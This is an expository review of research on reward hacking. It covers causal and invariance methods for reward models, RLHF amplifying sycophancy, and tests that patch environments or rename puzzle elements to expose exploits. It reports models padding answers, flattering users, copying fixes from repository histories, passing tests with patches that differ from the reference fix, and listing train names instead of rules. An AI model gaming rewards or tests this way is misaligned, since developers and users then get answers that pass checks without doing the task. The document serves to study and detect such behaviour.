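The defenders' reply succeeds as a defence of testing, since choosing a harmless change is still easier than writing a correct reward, but it is a weaker defence of invariance methods. Invariant causal prediction was attractive partly because researchers didn't have to know which variables had changed, or why. In the hospital example, they could use the method to learn which measurements to trust because the records included the severity of each infection. The records of the grasping task contain only the evaluators' readings. If two scorers disagree, at least one is wrong, but a person has to decide which, and a patch can be wrong too. If both scorers share a flaw that nobody suspects, an exploit that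 relies on it passes the test.

A reliable second scorer is sometimes available. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained models to write programs, using an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes as the reward. It reports how often the programs passed these tests and, separately, how often they passed "gold" tests. A gap between the two rates shows directly that the training reward is too generous. Changing the environment is more useful when no such scorer exists or when it costs too much to use often. For deployed assistants, there may be no written standard from which to build one. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats the user's prompt as the specified reward and the user's intent as the true one, and prompts omit many of the requirements that users intend.

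The wrong-label argument is also weaker when the flaw is in the simulator rather than the scorer. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. If its reward was the distance it covered, the score was accurate, because the robot did cover that distance. In a simulator with more realistic physics, the same scoring rule would presumably give the slide a low score, just as the unchanged rule in CoinRun gives a low score to an agent that misses the coin.

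Some scorers are themselves predictors, which further complicates the argument. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) distinguishes rewards that leave out part of the task, such as those that check only a final answer, from learned reward models that have picked up features like text style or answer length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* draws a causal graph for such a reward model, in which length can affect the predicted reward but not the true one. The human judgements used to train the model may have been good, so the reward model has taken a shortcut in the ordinary sense. But for the agent that learns to write longer answers, length is a real cause of the reward.

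## Whether learned rewards make the comparison exact

A reward model is a neural network that scores answers to predict which of two a person would prefer. Developers of language models train it on annotators' choices between pairs of answers, much as Christiano and colleagues did with video clips, so that the chosen answer gets a higher score. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the scores determines the predicted probability that a person chooses the first answer, which is 50 percent if the scores are equal, 73 percent if the first answer leads by 1 and 88 percent if it leads by 2. The developers then train a language model (the policy) to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

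The specified reward is therefore the output of a predictor, which can take a shortcut in the ordinary sense, such as scoring length instead of quality. As with the hovering hand, training the policy then changes the data. Once the policy writes longer answers without improving them, length stops indicating quality.

### A length shortcut worked out

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, simulates this. A hidden variable, the user's engagement, raises both the quality of an answer's content, C, and its length, L. The annotators care only about content:

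- Preference = 2C + noise

The reward model receives the exact length but only a noisy measure of content. An ordinary regression of preference on these two inputs gives length a weight of about 0.53, although length has no effect on preference.

Fokoué attributes this weight to the hidden common cause, but it also requires noise in the content measure. Suppose engagement has a variance of 1, content and length each equal engagement plus noise with a variance of 0.5, and measuring content adds more noise with a variance of 0.5. With unlimited data, the regression puts a weight of 1.25 on measured content and 0.5 on length. With a perfect measure of content, the weights would be 2 and 0. Length helps only because, among answers with the same measured content, longer ones tend to have better content.

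The policy can exploit this by padding its answers. In Fokoué's simulation, each extra unit of length adds about 0.53 to the reward and nothing to the preference. With the variances above, padding an answer by five units raises the reward by 2.5 points. Improving its content by two units raises the reward by the same amount, but also raises the preference by 4.

Fokoué's causal reward model uses double machine learning. It predicts the content measure and the preference from length, subtracts the predictions, and relates the two remainders. Length ends up with a weight of about 0, so padding an answer doesn't raise its reward. But this procedure estimates a weight only for content. It would leave length out even if the simulated annotators had liked long answers, so the zero is correct because Fokoué simulated annotators who did not. He also suggests randomly assigning answers to templates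 that fix their format regardless of content. That would be more informative, because it could show whether the format itself affects what people choose.

### Penalising a feature by name

Researchers who work with real reward models also have to decide which features shouldn't count. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, name the feature in advance, such as length. Ideally, they want counterfactual invariance, meaning that an answer would get the same reward if only that feature were different. They can't observe the same answer at two lengths, so they aim to make the reward statistically independent of the feature, a weaker condition that counterfactual invariance implies in their causal graph.

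To enforce this for length, they sort the answers into bins by length and add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry training objective that grows when the distribution of rewards differs between bins. The "unconditional" version of the penalty compares all the answers together, and the "conditional" version compares chosen and rejected answers separately.

The condition can be too strong. In Fokoué's simulation, even the ideal reward (2C) violates it because engaged users get answers that are both better and longer. With the variances above, the correlation between 2C and length is 0.67. Wang and colleagues exclude such cases by using a graph in which the legitimate part of an answer is independent of the spurious feature.

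Their experiments start from Llama-3 8B, an openly available language model. For one on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), they used prompts in which a user asks a question and suggests an answer. They added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer 80 percent of the time and to the rejected answer otherwise. After training, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 were sycophantic:

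| Reward model used to train the policy | Prompts with 50 sycophantic answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Causal, unconditional | 62.64% |
| Causal, conditional | 19.78% |

The reduction is large, but the user's suggestion is always correct in the prompt template, so the experiment measures how well the penalty removes a stock phrase, not whether the model contradicts a user who is wrong. According to a footnote, "true" causality refers to what the user believes to be true, an odd standard for a method meant to reduce flattery.

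In another experiment, Wang and colleagues filtered review datasets so that every positive review was linked to one concept, such as food on Yelp. The conditional penalty reduced a measure of price bias from 18.88 to 0.52 and raised accuracy. On film reviews, it also reduced the bias, but average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concepts fell from 73.9 to 57.6 percent, not far above chance. The unconditional penalty removed less of the bias on film reviews but raised accuracy to 88.0 percent. They leave this trade-off to future work.

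### Letting the labels decide

Naming features works only for exploits that somebody has anticipated. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* proposes a method, CausalRM, that doesn't need a list. It divides the network's internal summary of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and trains them with several objectives:

- The reward depends only on the causal part, which has to predict the annotators' choices.
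- A limit on information discourages the causal part from keeping anything it doesn't need for this.
- A second predictor, the adversary, tries to guess the choices from the non-causal part, while the network learns to make it fail.
- The two parts together must be able to reconstruct the original summary, so that the network can't simply throw information away.

The comparison included an ordinary reward model and two other methods, GoalRM and InfoRM. InfoRM also limits information but has no separate non-causal part. The researchers measured how often each reward model ranked a pair of mathematical solutions correctly, and how often a policy trained with it then got the right final answer. On problems from outside the training distribution, the averages were:

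| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Policy's final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

CausalRM did best on both measures, though its policy was only about a point ahead of GoalRM's. InfoRM ranked pairs about as well as the ordinary model, but the policy trained on it got half the problems wrong, compared with 20 percent before RLHF. During training, its predicted reward diverged sharply from the answers' accuracy. A reward model can therefore do well on a fixed set of answers and still be easy to exploit, because training leads the policy to produce answers that the set doesn't contain.

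CausalRM was also less sensitive to length. When the researchers grouped solutions by length, its average reward barely differed between groups, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The other models gave noticeably lower rewards to longer solutions, whereas the usual complaint about chatbots is that longer answers earn higher rewards.

In a further test, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of the chosen answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones, and trained new reward models on the altered data. At test time they added it to 30 percent of each. On dialogue from the training distribution, the ordinary model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than when it was trained on unaltered data. The drop was 4.0 points for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM.

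It isn't obvious why CausalRM does so well here. The phrase predicts the annotators' choices in the altered training data, so it meets the requirement for the causal part. In principle, the adversary makes this worse, because it pushes anything that predicts the choices out of the non-causal part. InfoRM's result suggests that the limit on information accounts for some of the robustness. But nothing in the objective separates a phrase that predicts the choices from a virtue that predicts them equally well, and the two look alike when there is only one training environment.

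### Editing the answers

The third approach comes closest to a test with patched environments. *DynaCF* edits the chosen answer in a pair, changing its formatting, verbosity, tone or stock phrases while trying to preserve its content. The more the edits shift the model's preference, or if they reverse it, the less weight the pair gets in training, from 1 down to a minimum of 0.1. The edits follow hand-written rules, with checks that, for example, the numbers in a mathematical answer are unchanged.

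The method repeats this measurement throughout training because a pair that is harmless early can become a problem once the model has learned the shortcut. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a test in which style often points to the wrong answer, a reward model with 4 billion parameters scored 41.3 percent with ordinary training and 50.0 percent with DynaCF. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.8 to 54.4 percent. When the researchers measured sensitivity only once, before training, the smaller model scored 38.5 percent, which is worse than with no correction.

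Guessing would score 50 percent, so the smaller model went from being misled by style to doing no better than chance. The researchers acknowledge that their edits may sometimes remove useful information or leave part of the shortcut in place.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, again name the spurious features, but handle several at once. They note that methods such as invariant risk minimization need data labelled by spurious attribute, which is hard to get for human preferences. They therefore compute length and vocabulary variety with simple rules, and have GPT-4o rate each answer for sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. The training objective penalises correlations between these features and the reward. Their model averaged 71.0 percent on RM-Bench, against 70.1 percent for the next best in their comparison, but only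 46.9 percent on the hard part.

It is strange to find helpfulness on this list, since most developers want a reward model to track it. The choice of features is clearly a decision about the intended objective, and the methods differ in who makes it:

| Method | What it treats as non-causal | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A stock phrase, length, the topic of a review, demographic groups | The researchers, separately for each experiment |
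| CausalRM | Whatever doesn't help to predict the annotators' choices | The labels |
| DynaCF | Formatting, verbosity, tone, stock phrases | The researchers, through their editing rules |
| Ye and colleagues | Length, vocabulary, and ratings of sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness | The researchers, with GPT-4o supplying the ratings |

### When annotators like the feature

Now suppose that the annotators in Fokoué's simulation do like long answers, so that:

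- Preference = 2C + 0.5L + noise

With the same variances as before, the regression now gives length a weight of 1. Half of this comes from the model's poor measure of content, and the other half from the annotators. A method that perfectly identified the causes of the annotators' choices would remove only the first half. Length is now a direct cause of the label, so invariant causal prediction would correctly return it. The earlier wrong-label argument about the camera also applies to the annotators.

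A penalty on a named feature can remove both halves. Wang and colleagues expect human labels to be biased, so their causal graph includes an arrow from the spurious feature directly to the label. Their penalty deals with this bias because they have decided that length shouldn't count. CausalRM has no rule excluding length, so a preference that annotators really have belongs in its causal part.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse what happens to such a taste during training. For prompts in which the user holds a false belief, they use a standard formula for the ideal result of RLHF. The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimisation, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Under this formula, RLHF increases agreement with the false belief exactly when agreeing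 answers have a higher average e^(βr) than correcting ones.

For example, suppose the original model agrees with the user 20 percent of the time, and every agreeing answer gets 1 point more than every correcting one. Agreement rises to 40 percent when β is 1, 65 percent when it is 2 and 83 percent when it is 3. Sampling eight answers and keeping the one with the highest reward also gives 83 percent. If the original model almost never agreed, agreement would rise very little at moderate β, because there would be few agreeing answers to promote.

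Optimisation can only amplify a bias towards agreement that the reward already has, and Shapira and colleagues trace that bias to the annotators. They derive the smallest correction that stops agreement from rising, a penalty that would subtract 1 point from every agreeing answer in the example. Applying it requires knowing which of the users' beliefs are false.

Collecting more labels doesn't remove a bias that annotators share. Companies often check label quality by measuring how far annotators agree, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can bias them all in the same direction, in which case they would agree and pass the check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, treats sycophancy as one of many biases that come from annotators and that labelling instructions often fail to cover. It considers verbosity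 and formatting habits easier to detect and correct.

### How much of the bias is in the labels

The most direct evidence comes from Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they used a language model to rewrite answers to have more of it while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the choices of four reward models trained on the same preference data.

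Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models, so people slightly disliked the features the models rewarded. On this measure, much of the bias is in the models, which supports the comparison with shortcuts.

The average hides large differences between features, however. When only one answer in a training pair used a list, the original annotators had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. The reward models' preference for lists closely matched that of the judges in the new experiment, so this bias, if it is one, comes mostly from the labels. The annotators had chosen the answer with more jargon only 54.4 percent of the time, but the reward models' choices differed from the new judges' on more than half of the jargon pairs. The models seem to have turned a slight tilt in the data into a strong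 preference. Their choices differed from the judges' just as often for vagueness.

Sycophancy is harder to assign. The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but they disagreed with people on about 40 percent of the pairs.

These figures can't be used to divide the bias between the labels and the models. The judges were paid online workers in the United States and Britain, not the annotators who had produced the training data. The rewritten answers were also crude. One of the flattering ones begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", and people who aren't swayed by that might still be swayed by subtler flattery. If so, the experiment underestimates how much of the bias is in the labels.

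Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to remove the biases. They rewrote rejected answers to exaggerate one of the features, then added training pairs in which the originally chosen answer beat the rewritten one. Overall, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, the features on which the models had disagreed with people most. The models' average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

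But the disagreement rate rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. The models' preference for lists had matched people's, and their preference for flattery had been slightly weaker. The new pairs pushed both below the human level. This is probably a loss for lists, which readers may find easier to use, but it may be an improvement for flattery, since a designer who wants honest answers doesn't want the model to reward flattery as much as annotators do. Because the disagreement rate rose in both cases, the designer can't use it to decide which change to keep.

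## How many changed environments a verdict needs

Most of the theorems and benchmarks that count against invariance methods apply to cases where researchers must work with whatever environments they find. A tester who suspects an exploit can usually change the simulator or the scorer, which removes some of the limits those results show.

### Two flaws and two patches

One of those limits, from Rosenfeld and colleagues, is that IRM needs more training environments than environmental features. In the example with two environments and two environmental features, the sum of the two features looked perfectly stable.

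The same numbers can arise in a simulator. Suppose the simulator that throws a stamping robot forward has a second bug that adds energy when a knee hits the end of its range. The robot has learned to stamp and to lock its knees, and each bug adds 2 metres to its distance. Two programmers rewrite different parts of the simulator, and each unknowingly removes one of the bugs.

| Version | Stamping bug | Knee bug | Metres gained from bugs |
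|---|---|---|---|
| First rewrite | Present | Fixed | 2 |
| Second rewrite | Fixed | Present | 2 |
| Both bugs fixed | Fixed | Fixed | 0 |

The robot covers the same distance in both rewrites, as would a robot that exploited neither flaw. In the third version, the gain is 0 for any mixture of stamping and knee-locking. A tester who knows the flaws can therefore use just two environments, the original simulator and one with every flaw fixed, however many flaws there are.

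So the number of environments matters when testers vary them without knowing the flaws, because each environment they happen to find rules out only some of the misleading combinations. A tester who knows the flaws is limited by how complete the list of flaws is.

Even with blind variation, the number of environments needed depends on the method. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) study a similar model in which the spread of the spurious features, and the correlations among them, also differ at random between environments. IRM and ERM can still fail if the environments don't outnumber the spurious features. The paper's method divides the environments into small groups and works through them in turn, each time keeping only the combinations of features whose spread, given the label, is the same throughout the group. A misleading combination that happens to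 match in one group is unlikely to match in the next, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a known number of invariant features. But it suggests that a tester with only the two rewrites could benefit from comparing the scatter from run to run as well as the average distance. Two bugs that add the same average distance may well add different amounts of scatter.

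### When one patch is not enough

The gains from the two bugs add up, so the robot would gain 4 metres in the original simulator. A tester who compared that with either rewrite would notice a drop. Flaws that can replace one another are harder to detect. For example, a model that copies a finished fix from a repository needs only one copy. Copies can be in version histories and build files, and *Maco-RL* describes another in a parallel source folder, where a model recovered the code and then fixed its import errors.

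Suppose a repository contains ten such copies, and a model that can't write the fix itself can find all of them. There are 1,024 ways to choose which copies to delete, and the model succeeds in all but the one where all ten are deleted. Someone with the full list of copies can make that version first, but someone who tossed a coin for each copy would have to make about 3,000 versions to have a 95 percent chance of including it.

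Peters and colleagues give a similar example for invariant causal prediction, with two causes, A and B, of a target Y:

- A ← noise
- B ← −A + noise
- Y ← A + B + noise

If each noise term is Gaussian with a variance of 1, Y has a variance of 2. Fixing either A or B alone at 0 leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, so the empty set passes and ICP returns nothing. Fixing both at once would reduce the variance to 1. Peters and colleagues treat this kind of cancellation as a special case, which is reasonable for natural data. In the repository, however, the model keeps searching until it finds another copy to replace the missing one, so the cancellation is not a coincidence.

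Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020), in *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, propose rules for choosing each experiment based on the previous ones. Under their assumptions, changing a direct cause of the target is enough for ICP to identify that cause. If none of the changes affects the target, directly or indirectly, the empty set stays stable no matter how many there are.

In Gamella and Heinze-Deml's simulations, their proposed rules did better than choosing at random over a large range of settings. One of these rules drops a variable from further experiments if changing it did not affect the target's distribution. But in the repository with ten copies, this rule would drop each leak after one patch. Gamella and Heinze-Deml assume that the kind of cancellation in the example with A and B does not occur, and interchangeable leaks also violate that assumption.

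A tester can avoid this by starting with every known flaw fixed and restoring them one at a time, so that each flaw is tested alone. This would miss an exploit that needs two flaws, so the tester may need to restore some pairs as well.

Learning how all the parts of a system affect one another takes more experiments than this. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated how many are needed to find every causal relation among N variables. In the worst case, an experimenter who can randomise only one variable at a time needs N − 1 experiments, while one who can randomise any number at once needs log₂(N) + 1. For 16 variables, that is 15 and 5 experiments respectively.

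The saving comes from randomising half the variables at a time and dividing them differently in each experiment, so that for every pair, some experiment randomises one variable and leaves the other alone. One further experiment randomises nothing. Both counts assume no feedback loops and no unmeasured variable that affects two of the measured ones, so they too depend on a good list.

### Completing the list

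Researchers can plant flaws in an environment so that they know which ones it contains. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* adds flaws to text games and automatically records when a model uses one. In its version of Wordle, for example, the program accepts guesses that are too short and fills in the missing letters correctly. The method assumes that the original game has no bugs of its own.

In other environments, somebody has to search for exploits. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model of that name, describes an agent that the developers used to look for exploits in their training environments. The agent found many that they had not seen during training and that their cleanup didn't cover. They repeated the search until the agent found no more. One exploit in the report is to look up a newer release of the software and compare it with the old one to find the fix, which cleaning the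 repository would not prevent.

Whether a search finds an exploit depends on the searcher as well as the environment. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models attack 49 programming tasks by writing patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 tasks. With the same instructions, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three runs. Together the runs covered 35 different tasks, so each run missed six or seven that another run found.

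Not every difference from the reference fix is a fault. If we count only differences on inputs mentioned in the task, the newer model still succeeded on more tasks than the older one, between 9 and 12 compared with 4.

Corrupting correct outputs can also expose grader flaws that an attacker misses. Rajan did this for 40 scientific tasks, for instance by adding noise or shuffling rows. The graders for five tasks accepted some of the corrupted outputs, although none of the earlier one-shot attacks had succeeded on those five.

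### A strategy known to be legitimate

A patch that removes one flaw directly tests one hypothesis, that the strategy's success depends on that flaw. But the patch may also change the task, so a strategy that does the task as intended could fail too, like the grasping hand that dropped the heavy object. The tester therefore needs to apply the same patch to a *control*, a strategy known to do the task.

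| | Control still succeeds | Control fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspected strategy still succeeds** | It doesn't need this flaw, or the patch didn't remove it | The patch made honest work harder |
| **Suspected strategy fails** | Evidence that it relied on the flaw | No verdict, because the patch may have broken the task |

Rajan's attempts to repair the programming tasks show how often patches go wrong. A language model wrote new tests that were supposed to reject known exploits, and Rajan ran each one on the reference fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the reference fix. Some contradicted the program's documented behaviour, and others imported code from the wrong place, so they would reject every honest solution along with the exploits.

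In a run without this control, a language model judge concluded that the new tests had repaired seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. The control can't catch every bad test. Over four runs, the judge approved 16 tests that did not block the exploit, since both the exploit and the reference fix passed them.

One control may not represent every honest strategy. Rajan also examined solutions from a model's training data and found 169 that had passed their tests but differed from the reference fix on a case described in the task. A reviewing model classified 91 as harmless because they differed only in details such as ordering or formatting. If a patched scorer required the reference fix's ordering, the control would pass and harmless solutions with a different ordering would fail, which is the pattern that is supposed to reveal an exploit. Several controls are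 better than one, especially if they resemble the suspected strategy in everything except its use of the flaw.

A suspected exploit can also turn out to be a correct solution. When Rajan's attacker did not see the reference fix, 28 of the 91 passing patches it offered as exploits matched that fix apart from trivial differences. If nobody has yet done a task properly, there may be no correct solution to use as a control.

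### Output, policy or training procedure

A tester can apply a change to a finished output, a trained policy or the whole training procedure, and the same result means something different in each case.

| Held fixed | If success disappears | If success survives |
|---|---|---|
| Output | This output depended on what changed | This output didn't depend on it, but the system's next one might |
| Policy | The policy needed what changed, or the new version confused it | The policy does the task, or it can use another flaw |
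| Training procedure | Training no longer finds a high-scoring strategy | Training finds one, which may be honest or a new exploit |

Holding the output fixed gives the clearest verdict. Helff and colleagues do this with renamed trains, and Rajan does it by running new tests on old patches. The method works well for answers and programs, which anyone can score again.

Replaying works less well for a series of actions, because an action that made sense in the original environment may not make sense in the changed one. If someone recorded the movements of a robot that walked without using an exploit and replayed them on a slightly softer floor, the robot might well fall over. Replaying can fail even without a patch. When Rajan replayed the actions from 147 successful runs on a set of computer tasks, five no longer passed the same checks.

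A policy can adjust its actions to the new environment, so a tester can let it run there instead of replaying a recording. But the policy may fail only because the environment looks unfamiliar. Saengkyongam and colleagues rule this out in their theory of invariant policies by assuming that any observation possible in one environment is possible in all of them. A patch that adds white lines to every image breaks this assumption, and a network that has never seen such lines might fail even if it really grasps the object without them. A hand-written controller that doesn't use the camera would be a poor control here, because the lines can't affect it. A network trained on the same kind of images to copy real grasps would be a better one.

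Unlike a feature, an agent may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

Retraining gives evidence about the patched environment, not about the old strategy. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained language models in 72 simulated systems of rules, such as the conditions attached to airline tickets. A model earned reward for strategies that scored well under the rules. Whenever it found a loophole, the researchers' program wrote a rule to close it, added the rule to the model's instructions and continued training.

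Liu and colleagues extended five of these experiments from 10 rounds to 100. The best scores mostly came early, but the number of loopholes found kept growing until the end. In the simulations of drug patents and credit cards, later strategies kept the underlying exploit and adapted to the wording of the new rules. They attribute this to patches that addressed how an exploit looked rather than how it worked. The results depend partly on another language model, which simulated the consequences of each strategy and judged whether it matched a known loophole. In a sample of 100 such judgements, it agreed with human reviewers on 93.

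If a tester had checked one of the early strategies against the new rule, the strategy would have failed. The tester would have been right to call it an exploit, even if the score after retraining was as high as before.

### Ninety successes before, eighty after

Suppose that a trained policy succeeds in 90 of 100 runs before a patch and 80 of 100 after it. The success rate fell by 10 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is:

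- √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.05, or 5 points

The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.2 to 19.8 points, so it only just excludes zero. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't rely on the normal approximation, gives a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The tester therefore has only weak evidence that the patch reduced the success rate.

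The result rules out a policy that usually relies on this flaw and has no substitute for it, because its success rate would have fallen much further. The same totals could come from a policy that does the task in most runs and uses the exploit in one run out of ten, or from a policy that never uses the exploit but for which the patched task is a little harder.

It helps to use the same 100 starting positions before and after the patch. If the 10 runs that failed before fail again and 10 others also fail, every run whose result changed got worse. If the patch made no difference, a result at least this one-sided would have a probability of only 0.002. If the 10 earlier failures all succeed and 20 other runs fail, there are still 90 successes before the patch and 80 after, but the probability is 0.10. With paired runs, the tester can also see which ones to watch.

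The control also has sampling error. Suppose its successes fall from 90 to 85, so that the suspected policy has fallen by 5 points more. If the runs are independent, the interval for this extra drop goes from −8.4 to 18.4 points, so there is no good evidence that the patch hurt the suspected policy more than it hurt the honest control.

The tester would need about 385 runs of each version, not counting the control, to measure the original drop of 10 points to within 5 points either way. A very large drop is much easier to detect. If the policy went from 18 successes in 20 runs to 1 in 20 while the control stayed near 18, the tester would not need more runs.

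Trying many patches also makes false alarms more likely. If a tester tries 20 harmless patches at a 5 percent significance level each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent, assuming the tests are independent. Gamella and Heinze-Deml deal with the same problem by dividing the significance level by the number of rounds of experiments. With 20 patches, each test would use a level of 0.25 percent, and a drop from 90 to 80 would no longer be close to significant.

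These calculations all concern one trained policy. For a verdict on a training procedure, the sample size is the number of agents trained, however many test runs each one completes. In Sonar and colleagues' experiment with doors, the door-opening technique learned with PPO varied between training runs, so testing any one robot on a thousand doors would have shown only what that robot had learned.

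## How well invariance tests catch exploits in practice

Helff and colleagues call their test with renamed trains *isomorphic perturbation testing*, because the two versions of each puzzle have the same logical structure. A program scores the same finished answer twice, once on each version, so repeating the test gives the same verdict and sampling error hardly matters.

### The train puzzles

The puzzles come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark with 20 difficulty levels, and the solver has to find a minimal rule. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car called car0 and goes east, and train1 has a blue car called car1 and goes west.

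The usual check tests whether the answer gives every train the right direction. The second check repeats this test after renaming both the trains and their cars. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the first check but fails the second.

| Answer | Original names | New names | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | Pass | Pass | Real rule |
| train0 goes east | Pass | Fail | Shortcut |
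| A train goes east if it has car0 | Pass | Fail | Shortcut |
| A train goes east if it has a blue car | Fail | Fail | Mistake |

The third answer has the form of a rule but still depends on a name. GPT-5 gave a longer answer of this kind to one puzzle, that named one car from each of several trains. Helff and colleagues find this more worrying than an undisguised list and suggest that training may reward models for hiding what they do. But the puzzle asked for a rule, so the model may only have followed the requested form.

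### Which models listed names

Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 puzzles to each of 14 models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. They compared models trained with and without reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and the result is the reward. The eight models trained without it took no shortcuts in 8,000 answers. But the researchers had to presume how OpenAI had trained its models.

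The results for the other models were mixed. "Hard" puzzles are those in the top five levels. The last column shows the score under the usual check, which counts shortcuts as well as real solutions.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hard puzzles solved with a real rule | Hard puzzles that pass the usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 84 | 44% | 68% |
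| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 models, found a real rule for only 3 percent of the hard puzzles, yet it would appear to be the best at them under the usual check.

Only 40 of the shortcuts were in the ten easier levels, and 458 were in the ten harder ones. (The paper's detailed table differs from these totals by one case each, and gives 83 rather than 84 for GPT-5 mini at high effort.) GPT-5 nano accounts for nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts, so the totals mostly describe one model. But GPT-5 mini shows the same pattern at high effort, with about 70 percent of its shortcuts in the hardest quarter of the puzzles. We would expect this if models list names when they can't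 find a rule.

It is less clear that verifiable rewards explain the difference between the two groups. Every model that took shortcuts used at least 4.9 million tokens (words or pieces of words) on the benchmark, and no model trained without verifiable rewards used more than 3.5 million. GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low effort, when it used 1.2 million tokens. The models without shortcuts may therefore have differed in how long they reasoned as well as in how they were trained. Long reasoning can't fully explain the difference either, because the two OLMo-3 models used at least 16 million tokens and took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same kind of training as OLMo-3 32B, took 13 shortcuts.

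### Training with each verifier

To test whether the verifier was responsible, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the puzzles for about 500 steps each. One copy earned its reward from the usual check and the other from the check with new names. Everything else was the same, and the maximum reward was 10.

In the run with the usual check, the researchers also recorded what the answers would have earned with new names. The two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the score with the original names kept rising while the one with new names levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the other run, the two scores stayed together throughout.

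This is much better evidence than the comparison between models, because the two copies differed only in the verifier. It shows that a verifier with this flaw can teach a model to list names, although each verifier had only one run and the model was fairly small.

With the repaired verifier, the gap between the scores would have been zero even if the second copy had learned an exploit that survived renaming. The gap counts only answers that stop working when the names change, and the second copy earned nothing for such answers.

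Such an exploit could describe each eastbound train by its attributes instead of its name, with one clause per train, for example "a train goes east if it has a short red car and a long blue one, or if it has three green cars". This is still a list of the trains, but both checks would accept it because they test whether the directions are right, not whether the rule is minimal. A tester could catch it with new trains that follow the true rule, since the list would probably be wrong about some of them.

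### Why renaming gives a clear verdict

A tester who changes a simulator has to judge whether the task is still the same. With the trains, the tester can prove that it is. If a rule mentions only attributes, its truth can't depend on what the trains are called, so any correct rule without names must pass again after the trains are renamed. The tester doesn't need a control to check this.

The puzzles also suited the test because their instructions make clear that the answer is a pattern in the attributes and does not depend on the names. In a programming task, though, a name can be part of the requirements. If a tester renamed a function in the hidden tests and then rescored finished programs, every honest program that used the old name would fail.

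Helff and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single benchmark and that the results may not extend to mathematical, causal or other kinds of reasoning. No replication seems to have been published yet.

### Removing a hint or a loophole

A paper from September 2026 applies the same pass-then-fail idea to mathematics and code. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, define *shortcut reasoning* as reasoning whose answer passes when a hint or loophole is present and fails when it is removed. They create three situations in which this can happen:

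- **Open hint.** The prompt includes the correct answer and attributes it to a Stanford professor.
- **Hidden hint.** In mathematics, the correct answer appears as the number of the question. In code, it appears at the start of the prompt without explanation. The researchers train the model on such prompts until it learns to use them.
- **Biased verifier.** In mathematics, the verifier also accepts any answer divisible by 5, and in code, any answer that contains a 2. The researchers train the model with this verifier.

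For the biased verifier, they rescore the same answer with a correct one, as Helff and colleagues do. If the right answer is 12 and the model outputs 20, the answer passes the biased verifier only because of the bias.

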